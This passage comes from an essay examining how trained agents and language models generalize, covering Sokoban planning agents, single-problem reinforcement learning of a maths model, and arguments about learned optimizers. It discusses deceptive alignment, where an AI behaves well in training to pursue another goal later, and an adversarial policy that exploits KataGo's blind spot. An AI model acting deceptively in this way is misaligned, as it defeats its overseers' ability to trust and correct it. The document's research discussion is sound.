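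Their model of this process treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises its features' values until their sum reaches a ceiling. The table shows training first on a red cross and then on a red ring, assuming that the ceiling is 4, all features start at 0, and every feature learns at the same rate. In the fitted model, rates differ, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

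| After training on | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross in total | Red ring in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Under the model, the agent should still prefer the red cross after the second stage. The value of red carries over from the first stage, so the ring gains less value before the red ring reaches the ceiling. Training longer on red rings would not change this, because the red ring is already at its ceiling and the crosses never appear. If the stages were reversed, the agent would prefer the red ring. The same two tasks therefore lead to different goals depending on their order, which is a simple form of path dependence.

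The fitted model has 57 constants, shared by all agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well overall, so order probably explains only a small part of the variation. They used one type of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent from a single random start.

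### Planning in Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban requires more foresight than running to the right. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a large set of generated ten-by-ten levels with four boxes each. The network had a memory and processed each position several times before choosing a move, but it contained no game simulator or search procedure.

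After a billion steps, the agent solved 99% of test levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and two networks with built-in planning procedures solved 84% and 56%.

Guez and colleagues could not point to a search procedure in the network, so they looked for evidence of planning in the agent's behavior. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from a limited number of levels, and do better with more time to compute. The agent met all three criteria. It still performed well on new levels after training on much smaller sets, and larger networks did better on levels harder than those in training. The agent also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time at the start, during which its network kept running but it made no move.

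These effects could in principle come from something other than planning, so later researchers looked inside such networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted which way the agent would push boxes later in the level, and altering the corresponding activity changed what the agent did. This is stronger evidence of a plan than good play alone because it shows that the agent acts on the information. Agents trained only on levels with four boxes also formed routes between boxes and targets in levels with five or six.

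The learned procedure has limits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) adapted a trained network to levels larger than ten squares by ten. Two to four extra thinking steps helped somewhat on most sets of levels, but larger numbers, up to 128, did not. In one test, the agent had to push boxes along a path that zigzagged through vertical lanes. It solved levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, with five lanes, but in larger ones it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes and could not find the rest of the route.

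The network learned a general method for solving puzzles that worked on layouts it had never seen, but the method did not work for paths of every length. Training on small levels did not reward improvement on longer paths.

### A blind spot in Go

Go programs have trained far longer than any of these agents, under rules that never change. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned by playing many millions of games against itself and uses explicit search to choose its moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, with KataGo running at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human.

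The opponent did not play Go well in general. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not react to the danger until too late. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and a human expert could learn it and win without computer help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including training on such positions. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

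KataGo trained by playing against itself, so it mostly practised positions that its own style of play produced. Rings of this kind were probably rare among them. Go allows far more positions than any program can visit, and we can tell little from its fixed rules about which ones a training run will cover. CoinRun is a smaller example of the same problem. Agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin in one place learned less about the coin than agents trained on a set in which 2% of levels had it somewhere else.

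## A language model trained by reinforcement learning on one maths problem

Game agents usually start from random weights, so any skill they have comes from their training levels, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining and can already solve many of the problems it trains on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a single maths problem for up to 2,000 steps. With the best-suited model, test scores rose about as much as they did when training on 1,209 problems, and they kept rising after the model had learned to answer its one problem almost every time.

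### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, picking each token at random according to its probabilities. A solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning before it.

Wang and colleagues mostly used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares solutions to the same problem with each other. Each solution gets a weight

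A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group of eight. The update makes solutions with a positive weight more likely and solutions with a negative weight less likely. If four of the eight are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If seven are right, each of those gets +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight are right, every weight is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

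The training objective also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour and gave it an entropy bonus for spreading its probability over more tokens, which keeps its answers varied. At each step the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 copies of the problem, 1,024 in all, and training then updated its parameters eight times.

### One problem against 1,209

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. To choose a problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during the run. In the top-ranked problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the model must find the speed that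 gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

The constant of proportionality is 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.70. The stored answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The untrained model nearly always got as far as the cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training therefore taught it to round the answer incorrectly on a problem it could already solve.

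Another problem, ranked thirteenth, is about a line that cuts a circle, and its stored answer is correct. The untrained model solved it 21.9% of the time. The table shows the percentage solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the average over six maths tests including MATH500.

| Training set | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
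| Circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and reported the copy with the best average on the same six tests, so these figures are somewhat inflated. They did this for every trained row, which makes comparisons between rows more reliable than the scores themselves, but a one-point difference means little.

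Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised the best MATH500 score to between 64.0% and 74.4%. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard. The problem's topic hardly mattered, since training on the circle problem raised the algebra score from 37.1% to 89.5%.

In other models, training on one problem did not match training on the full set so closely. On the six-test average, a larger Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters rose from 22.4% to 40.2% with the wind problem and to 42.8% with all 1,209. A model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 49.1% with all of them. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct barely improved either way, from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to 19.8% with all of them.

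### Scores after the model has learned its problem

The main model's accuracy on its single training problem approached 100% before step 100. The table shows the progress of the run on the wind problem, along with the share of MATH500 answers that the model placed in the marked box the grading program checks.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 score (%) | 36.0 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 |
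| Answers in the box (%) | 59.6 | 83.6 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.2 |

The model gained 33.8 of its 38 points in the first 60 steps. The remaining 4.2 points, or 21 problems, took another 1,800 steps. This run reached its best MATH500 score at step 1,860, so part of the late gain may be luck.

Wang and colleagues call the late improvement *post-saturation generalization*. The six-test average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 for the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 for the circle problem. The 9.9-point gain is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is measured from well after the model had learned the circle problem, so it might include recovery from a dip. When the model trained on all 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving at about step 1,000, while training accuracy was still below its ceiling at step 2,000.

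If the model always answers correctly, the weights A are all zero and the reward part of the update vanishes. According to the paper, the model keeps learning because the entropy bonus causes occasional mistakes. At a training accuracy of 99.5%, about 5 of the 128 groups at each step would contain a wrong answer, and a lone wrong answer gets a weight of −2.65. The reward part of the update, measured during the run, did not vanish after step 100. Without the entropy bonus, test scores improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the six-test average, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8.

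The model's solutions to the training problem also changed. At step 500 it wrote an ordinary solution to the wind problem, but by step 1,300 its solutions were longer and more varied in style. At step 1,860 it mixed correct working with long strings of unrelated words in several languages and fragments of computer code. Wang and colleagues date this breakdown to about step 1,400 for the wind problem and step 1,800 for the circle problem, after roughly 1.4 million and 1.8 million sampled solutions.

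The model's answers to test problems stayed readable throughout training. In the paper's example, the model at step 1,860 solved a cubic equation by a method it had not used at step 1,300. Words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common in its test answers late in training.

The gibberish probably arises because the grading program checks only the final answer, while the entropy bonus rewards unpredictable text. Once the model reliably produces the right answer, only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages nonsense in the text before it.

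### Format, randomness and skills from pretraining

Much of the gain came from fixing how the model presents its answers. The untrained model often did not put its answer in the box, and about 40% of its MATH500 solutions ended in endless repetition. Wang and colleagues trained it on the wind problem with a reward for any answer that the program could read, right or wrong. This alone raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, 80% of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and produced two thirds of the gain on the six-test average.

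The model learned more than to move answers it already had into the box. A second language model, told to look for the correct answer anywhere in the solution, gave scores of 35.8% before training and 74.6% at step 1,860, almost the same as the program's. However, a solution that runs into a loop contains no answer to find, so learning to finish, which is also a change of format, could raise both scores.

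The entropy bonus alone had a similar effect. With no reward for correct answers, 20 steps of training raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, to 63.4%. With more steps, the score soon fell to zero because the model's text became random. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain is another case of format repair. This is plausible, since a little extra randomness helps a model get out of a loop, but they did not test it.

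Changing the stored answer to the wind problem tested the role of the reward. The table shows the best MATH500 score in each case, with the entropy bonus on.

| Stored answer | Can the model learn to give it? | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0 |
| A large number unrelated to the problem | No, so it never earns a reward | 64.4 |

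Rewarding the answer 4 did worse than giving no reward. The reward can evidently reinforce bad reasoning as well as repair the format. Replacing the wind problem with its last step, the cube root of 2,048, reduced the MATH500 score to 65.4% and the six-test average to 30.0%, barely better than training on format. A problem that takes several steps apparently gives training more to reinforce than a single calculation does.

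Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the model acquired its mathematical skills in pretraining and that the single problem draws them out. One problem about wind or circles contains almost no new knowledge, yet training on it improved every area of maths. Putting the wind problem and the model's own solution into the prompt, with no training, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 59.0% on MATH500 and the 7-billion-parameter model from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% that the larger model reached with training.

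Comparisons within the Qwen family also support this explanation. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the small maths model already scored 73.4% on MATH500, and training on the wind problem raised it only to 74.6%. Training the untuned model on one problem brought it to about the same level as the instruction-trained version. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had less mathematical pretraining, went from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem but to 57.2% with 1,209.

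### Whether the test problems had leaked

The most serious objection is that the Qwen models may have seen MATH500's problems and solutions in training, in which case a higher score may reflect better recall. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH500 and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen2.5 models, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and each correctly answered at most 2%.

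Earlier work found that Qwen models improved on MATH500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result and found that random rewards gave Llama little benefit or harmed it. They trace the difference partly to GRPO's clipping, which stops the training objective from improving once an update moves a token's probability past a limit, in their example 20% either way. On average, random rewards push a probability back towards its old value only when it has passed one of these limits. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes from the two sides roughly cancel. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it is only pushed up. Memorized answers consist largely of high-probability tokens, so random rewards strengthen them.

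They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. The reward depended on how close the answer was to the correct one, so an answer of 99.8 would earn about 0.9 if the correct answer was 100. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards it did not improve reliably, and with inverted rewards its performance collapsed. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a Qwen model on problems it has never seen, if the rewards are accurate.

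Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recall mechanism inside the network. Training with uninformative or wrong rewards made the answers to MATH500 problems more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the problem text less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both became less predictable. Yan, Li and colleagues traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen model. Partly suppressing selected units there, on prompts that a detector flagged as suspicious, removed 19 of 128 MATH500 successes that the training had added and changed nothing on LiveMathBench.

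That test shows that at least 19 of the 128 added successes came from recall, while the other 109 remained. The number from recall is probably higher, because the detector had a strict threshold and the suppression was only partial. However, Yan and colleagues may overcount leaked problems, because they include any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include problems where training only repaired the format. They found a weaker leakage signal in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues mainly used.

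Neither critique tests training on one problem with a correct reward, so the best available check is to compare the gains on tests with different amounts of leakage. The table combines Wu and colleagues' leakage measurements with the scores Wang and colleagues report for the small Qwen model. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year, and Minerva Math has 272 university-level science problems.

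| Test | Completed word for word by Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | No training | Wind problem, format reward | Wind problem, correct-answer reward | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 8.3 |

Minerva Math is the best evidence that the gain is more than recall. The model could not recite the benchmark's problems, yet training on one problem more than tripled its score, and about a third of the increase remained after allowing for format. Yan and colleagues classify Minerva Math as contaminated because its scores jumped under uninformative rewards, but format repair could also cause that jump. The AIME 2025 gain, from 4.6% to 7.1%, is less than one extra problem out of 30, which is too small to settle the question.

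Leakage could also help explain why one problem did as well as 1,209 on MATH500. If training mostly teaches a model to finish its solutions and recall what it knows, a single problem may be enough. One problem also nearly matches the full set on the tests with little sign of leakage, though the full set is slightly ahead each time. The rise to 73.6% on MATH500 probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. A smaller improvement on unfamiliar problems is likely, but the evidence for it is limited.

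### Two uses of the word "grokking"

Test scores that keep rising after training accuracy reaches 100% resemble grokking. Wang and colleagues reject the comparison because grokking depends heavily on weight decay and their result does not. Training with the reward alone reached 71.8% on MATH500, and adding weight decay gave 71.4%.

This is a weak reason, because some networks grok without weight decay. The timing is a better reason, since this model made most of its progress on new problems while it was still learning its training problem. The late gains also depended on the entropy bonus, which varies the solutions the model samples, and a network trained repeatedly on a fixed table has no comparable source of variation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem the model has already learned limits this variation by penalizing any new style of solution that leads to a wrong answer, but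 they don't test this.

Other researchers use "grokking" for a sudden jump in the training reward itself. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write small programs in an unfamiliar language based on *Manufactoria*, a puzzle game about sorting robots. In one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts per problem before this training. It learned nothing from a reward given only for fully correct programs, because no program earned one. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all held-out puzzles in the family.

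In this case the model was also failing on its training problems during the plateau, so it had not memorized anything. The jump came when it found a strategy that worked, and it generalized to held-out puzzles at the same time because the 742 different training puzzles shared that strategy.

A curve of this shape can arise without a sudden change in how the model learns. Suppose the success rate p is small and grows at each step by an amount proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model has to sample a success before training can reinforce it, and the other because an update changes a rare behaviour's probability in proportion to how common it already is. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% then takes ten times as long as going from 0.1% to 1%, and a hundred times as long as going from 1% to 10%, so the curve looks flat and then rises steeply.

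A long plateau does not always end in a jump. In a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practising first on related puzzles about recognizing colour patterns led to near-complete success on the family that the model had mastered with partial credit, but practising on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

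Sun and colleagues also tested how far the new skill extended. After training on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model solved 50–75% of slightly harder cases but less than 10% of the hardest ones. It solved 60–70% of cases that required combining skills it had learned separately. It almost never solved cases that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

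### A fixed prompt with new answers

The dataset is fixed only in the sense that the question and the stored answer stay the same. The model writes the solutions it learns from, about two million in 2,000 steps. Each solution can be thousands of tokens long, so the model could keep writing new ones practically forever. The set-up is closer to a simulator with one starting position than to a set of labelled examples.

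Any text that ends in 12.8 earns the full reward, whether it contains a proof, a guess or nonsense. Without the entropy bonus, training changes almost nothing once every solution earns the reward, so the model should stay close to the first reliable way of answering it finds. With the bonus, training keeps pushing the model towards more varied text, and the gibberish after 1,400 steps is probably a stage on the way to the most random text that still ends correctly.

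The effect on the model's answers to other problems in the meantime is harder to predict. Training never samples those answers, so it affects them only through the parameters they share with the wind problem and the small penalty for drifting from the original model. In the small Qwen maths model they stayed good for 2,000 steps, but the scores of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to fall within 200 steps in almost every set-up Wang and colleagues tried. The model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 began to decline after about 100 steps when it trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer when it trained on 4 or 16.

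## The argument that long training yields a goal-directed system

The model trained on the wind problem could have given its one answer in many ways, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some writers on AI alignment expect a more predictable result from very long training on hard tasks. They expect a system that works out how to reach a goal, because a program that does this can be shorter than one that stores a response to every situation. The argument has four premises:

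1. Enough training produces near-perfect performance on the training cases.
2. Many different algorithms perform that well, including a lookup table.
3. Long training selects the simplest of these algorithms, whatever course the training takes.
4. On a hard task, the simplest algorithm is one that searches for ways to reach a goal.

If all four hold, long training on a hard task yields a goal-directed system. No single text sets out the argument in this form. The premise about simplicity comes from Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), about AI systems that behave well in training only because this serves some other goal later. The premise about search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which calls a learned algorithm a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for actions or plans that score well on some objective.

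Hubinger said he leaned only a little towards the view that the course of training doesn't matter, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls it unclear how far realistic training methods select for search.

### Near-perfect scores

The first premise has been proved for linear classifiers on separable data, and large image classifiers satisfy it in practice, even when trained on random labels. The premise cannot hold when the same input appears with two different labels, and too much weight decay can stop a network from fitting a training set it could otherwise learn.

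Reinforcement learning has more serious exceptions. Agents trained on a single hard Procgen level never found a reward. Unlimited training steps would fix this in principle, but they would not have helped the simulated ant that lost its ability to walk.

Hubinger assumes more than near-perfect scores on a fixed set. He supposes that designers keep adding cases on which a wrong rule fails, until a system can do well only if it fully understands what they want. He mentions the CoinRun agents that ran past the misplaced coin, and says designers can fix this by moving the coin during training. That is a reasonable guess about how developers will train future systems, but it describes a training set that grows. If the set of levels is fixed, more training steps never add the missing ones.

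### Many algorithms with the same score

The second premise is the safest of the four. Nanda and colleagues trained a model on about 3,830 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. A function that gets those sums right can give any of 113 answers to each of the other 8,939, so 113^8,939 functions fit the training set, and only one of them is addition modulo 113.

Hubinger proposed calling a training objective *outer aligned* if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, tries to do what people want. He explained that performing optimally in this limit means having the lowest possible loss on every data point the model ever encounters. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that a model only ever encounters a finite number of data points, so memorizing them would be enough. He assumed that Hubinger meant every data point the model *could* encounter.

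Hubinger rejected the change, saying that what a model could encounter is a counterfactual and hard to define. He said he needed only that the model give the best answer to every input it actually receives at any point. Another participant answered that this didn't meet the objection, because a table of the right answers to those inputs would always score perfectly but doesn't seem to be trying to do what anyone wants. If no such table counts as aligned, no objective can satisfy the definition.

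Hubinger's reply is partly persuasive, because "at any point" includes the period after training. Training on a fixed dataset could not produce a table of answers to inputs that nobody has seen yet, so a system that answered all of them correctly would almost certainly contain a general rule. But the objection is right about the training set alone, because a perfect score on finitely many cases never rules out a table. Any reason to expect something better than a table must therefore come from how training selects among the algorithms that fit the data.

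Hubinger doesn't treat this as automatic. When asked about changing what training favors to avoid deceptive systems, he said that almost every alternative people write down ends up with "something like lookup tables".

### High and low path dependence

Hubinger contrasts two views of how training selects a model. Under *high path dependence*, runs on the same data can produce very different models, depending on what each run learned first and which improvements were then within reach. Under *low path dependence*, which the third premise requires, similar runs all converge to essentially the same simple solution.

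He gives evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT trained further on the same data scored alike on similar data but sometimes behaved very differently on other tests. Reinforcement learning runs with identical settings may succeed or fail depending on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance events. On the other side, he cites grokking, because the networks all end up with the exact algorithm, and work by Mingard and co-workers. They estimated how likely each solution would be if network weights were drawn at random until a network fitted the data, and gradient descent found solutions with roughly those probabilities.

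Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that "path dependence" covers at least three separate questions:

- Would the same training process give an importantly different result from different starting weights?
- Would a slightly different process, with other settings, give a different result?
- Does the result depend on having to build the model one small step at a time, when a process that could jump straight to the end might choose something else?

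Evolution illustrates how the path could matter. Animals may lack wheels because no sequence of small, useful changes leads to one, though wheels may also work badly in most natural environments. Carlsmith points out that the BERT results concern starting weights and are compatible with Mingard's. Grokking shows that runs converge, but they might still converge on an algorithm that is easy to build in steps. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter.

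The two pieces of evidence for low path dependence also don't fit together well. If gradient descent behaves like a random draw from the networks that fit the training set, it favors simple solutions as soon as it reaches a network that fits, without further training. Grokking, however, requires further training, and it also depends on conditions such as weight decay and enough data.

Hubinger accepts, in a footnote to the talk, that weight decay mostly drives grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured how often a transformer with about 11,856 parameters grokked across many seeds. Whether it did depended on how much of the modular arithmetic table it trained on, and the amount needed varied mainly with the modulus. Grokking is therefore not a result that every run is bound to reach.

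Modular addition is also a favourable case because its table has one natural completion. Path dependence is low for behaviour but high for internal workings, since different networks settle on different frequencies. Training data that fit two natural rules make a harder test.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a task that models can solve by counting or by following nested structure. LSTMs, an older type of network with a memory, consistently learned the nested rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on their settings and random seed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained a large collection of models on a similarly ambiguous task based on matching brackets. A rule that only counts brackets accepts the string ")(", while a rule that checks whether they pair up rejects it. When a component was removed from one of these models,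 the effects on familiar data correlated only weakly with the effects on unfamiliar data. Studying a model closely on its training cases may therefore not reveal which rule it will follow elsewhere.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) did the same with English grammar. In "the key to the cabinets is here", the verb agrees with its subject, "key", and not with the most recent noun, "cabinets". If the two nouns agree in number in every training sentence, both rules fit the data. When the training sentences had an intermediate level of variety, models with different seeds generalized inconsistently.

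Hubinger illustrates his talk with a classifier that could sort objects by colour or by shape and always chooses colour. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* reports a less stable preference in reinforcement learning. It describes over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze where Langosco and colleagues' agents had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The new agents detected their goal through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the training with a new random seed could change what the agents preferred.

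None of these experiments trained forever, so they can't rule out convergence in the limit. Very long training could erase the effects of the starting point if it favoured one solution even slightly. Suppose each step raises the strength of one circuit relative to another by one part in a million. After ten million steps, the ratio has grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Carlsmith imagines training that first builds one kind of system and then steadily turns it into another that it slightly favours. If the advantage is exactly zero, no number of steps will produce this change. The linear classifier with squared loss that starts at a perfect fit never moves, even if a simpler solution exists.

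Where a consistent advantage exists, it does not necessarily favour the shortest program. Weight decay favours small weights, and plain gradient descent on a linear classifier favours a wide margin. Changing the units of the inputs can change which classifier has the widest margin, but it would hardly change the shortest description of the data. Long training can also move a network away from the general solution, as it did in Prakash and Martin's network.

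### When a rule is shorter than a table

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a reason to expect simple algorithms to be general. If training is biased toward algorithms with short descriptions, it will tend to find one that uses the structure of the task rather than one that stores the correct output for each input. This advantage depends on the number of cases.

In addition modulo 113, each answer is one of 113 numbers, so storing it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. A table of n answers therefore takes 6.8n bits, while a rule takes the same number of bits however many examples there are. If the rule takes 5,000 bits, the table is shorter for up to about 730 examples, or 6% of the 113² possible input pairs.

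| Cost of the rule (bits) | Examples at which the rule becomes shorter | Share of all 12,769 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 730 | 6% |
| 50,000 | about 7,330 | 57% |
| 100,000 | never | – |

In the last row, storing the answers always takes fewer bits than the rule, because all 12,769 answers take only about 87,000 bits. The length of the rule also depends on the machine that runs it. Addition modulo 113 takes a few characters in most programming languages, but a network has to express it in weights.

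*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes the same argument about a single maze. If the maze is long and complicated enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a general path-finding program. A training process that looks for short programs might then find a program that solves all mazes, even though it has seen only one maze. With four possible moves per square, each move takes 2 bits, so a 5,000-bit path-finder is shorter than the list only if the route is longer than 2,500 moves. The maze with the coin and the detour needed seven moves, or 14 bits. By this count, memorizing is the simplest solution for a small maze, and a perfect preference for simplicity would lead to the list of moves.

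Actual training departs from these counts in both directions. The networks that Power and colleagues trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 stored the answers, which take about 59,000 bits, even though the formula is one line long. For CIFAR-10, storage may take fewer bits than a rule. Fifty thousand labels with ten possible values take only about 166,000 bits, and nobody knows whether a good image classifier can be that short. Networks trained on the true labels still classify most new images correctly.

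*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives several reasons why training need not find the shortest program. Gradient descent makes small local changes, so it can reach an algorithm only along a path on which performance more or less keeps improving. A search procedure may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. The type of model also matters, since a table that learns each output separately will never contain a search procedure, however long it is trained. A classifier trained on random noise has no structure to compress.

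### From a rule to a search for a goal

Even if training finds a short general rule, the rule may not be goal-directed. The network that adds with angles and waves computes an answer and stops. *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes that noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play. Similarly, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected. This rule is much shorter than a program that compares possible routes, and it never represents the exit. It fails if the target is in the middle, beside a wall that isn't connected to the others.

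The paper's case for search rests on variety. It supposes an environment with N different instances, each of which needs a completely separate policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies, and P grows roughly with the number of training steps. Producing an algorithm that does x bits of its own searching costs f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into tuning responses, divided among the N instances. Search by the algorithm itself counts in full for every instance, so the total for each is

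(P − f(x))/N + x.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* assumes that training chooses the x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x. Here P is the total optimization power available in training, N is the number of task instances, x is the optimization power the learned algorithm applies to each instance, and f(x) is the part of P needed to find such an algorithm. If P is 100,000 and f(x) is 10x², the best x is N/20, as long as f(N/20) is no more than P, which holds for N up to 2,000.

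| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning for each instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 100,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 |

The paper's point is that with more instances, more of the work shifts to the algorithm's own search. But when training continues on a fixed set, the formula implies that all further training goes into tuned responses. If P rises tenfold to one million while N stays at 1,000, the best amount of search is still 50 bits, while the tuning for each instance rises from 75 to 975. If some finite amount of tuning is enough for perfect play, a long enough run can produce perfect play on every instance without any search.

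So this part of the argument depends on limited training over a wide range of situations, and unlimited training on a fixed set weakens it. The paper describes its formula as a toy model with questionable assumptions, so the numbers should not be relied on. The argument about short descriptions doesn't depend on the formula, but it needs training to keep favouring short descriptions once performance is perfect.

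The best evidence for learned search comes from the Sokoban agents, which trained on a very large set of levels, consistent with the argument that variety favors search. Their trouble with longer paths suggests that the search was only as general as the training levels required. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also predicts that favoring fast computation discourages search, since a network that must answer quickly does better by using results computed during training.

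### What convergence theorems cover

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions a related argument based on theorems that state when a reinforcement learning method, such as value iteration, converges to a policy with the highest possible reward. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration updates the value of every state, including ones the agent has never visited, so the drug's high value passes back from state to state until the policy is to cross the world and take it. A real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so sensible agents won't explore that way, and Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to them "even in spirit".

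The objection is weaker for a simulator, where an agent can die and restart any number of times. The obstacle there is the number of attempts needed, as it was for the coin that took 50 exact moves to reach. Even where a convergence theorem applies, it guarantees only the best action in each state of the training environment, which a table can store. It does not cover states outside that environment. The theorem therefore supports the premise about near-perfect scores in the argument about goals, but not the premise about search.

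Turner also objects to the idea that training on reward must produce a system that wants reward. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably choose reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without reward. In his example, an agent is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognizing rubbish and carrying it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if such thoughts were already guiding the agent. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with reward in training, so if the goal is the only red object, the agent is equally selected for reaching red things. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that aim to do this. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to methods like PPO that adjust the policy directly.

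One of the critics' two main replies was that the essay would be stronger if it claimed only that nobody will run training to convergence, and left open that agents might come to care about reward if somebody did. Turner answered that the limit often isn't well defined. Someone who appeals to it has to specify which situations the infinite data contain, whether the agent may alter or stop its own training, and whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first. The order can change the result, as it did for the images with a mixture of "cat" and "dog" labels.

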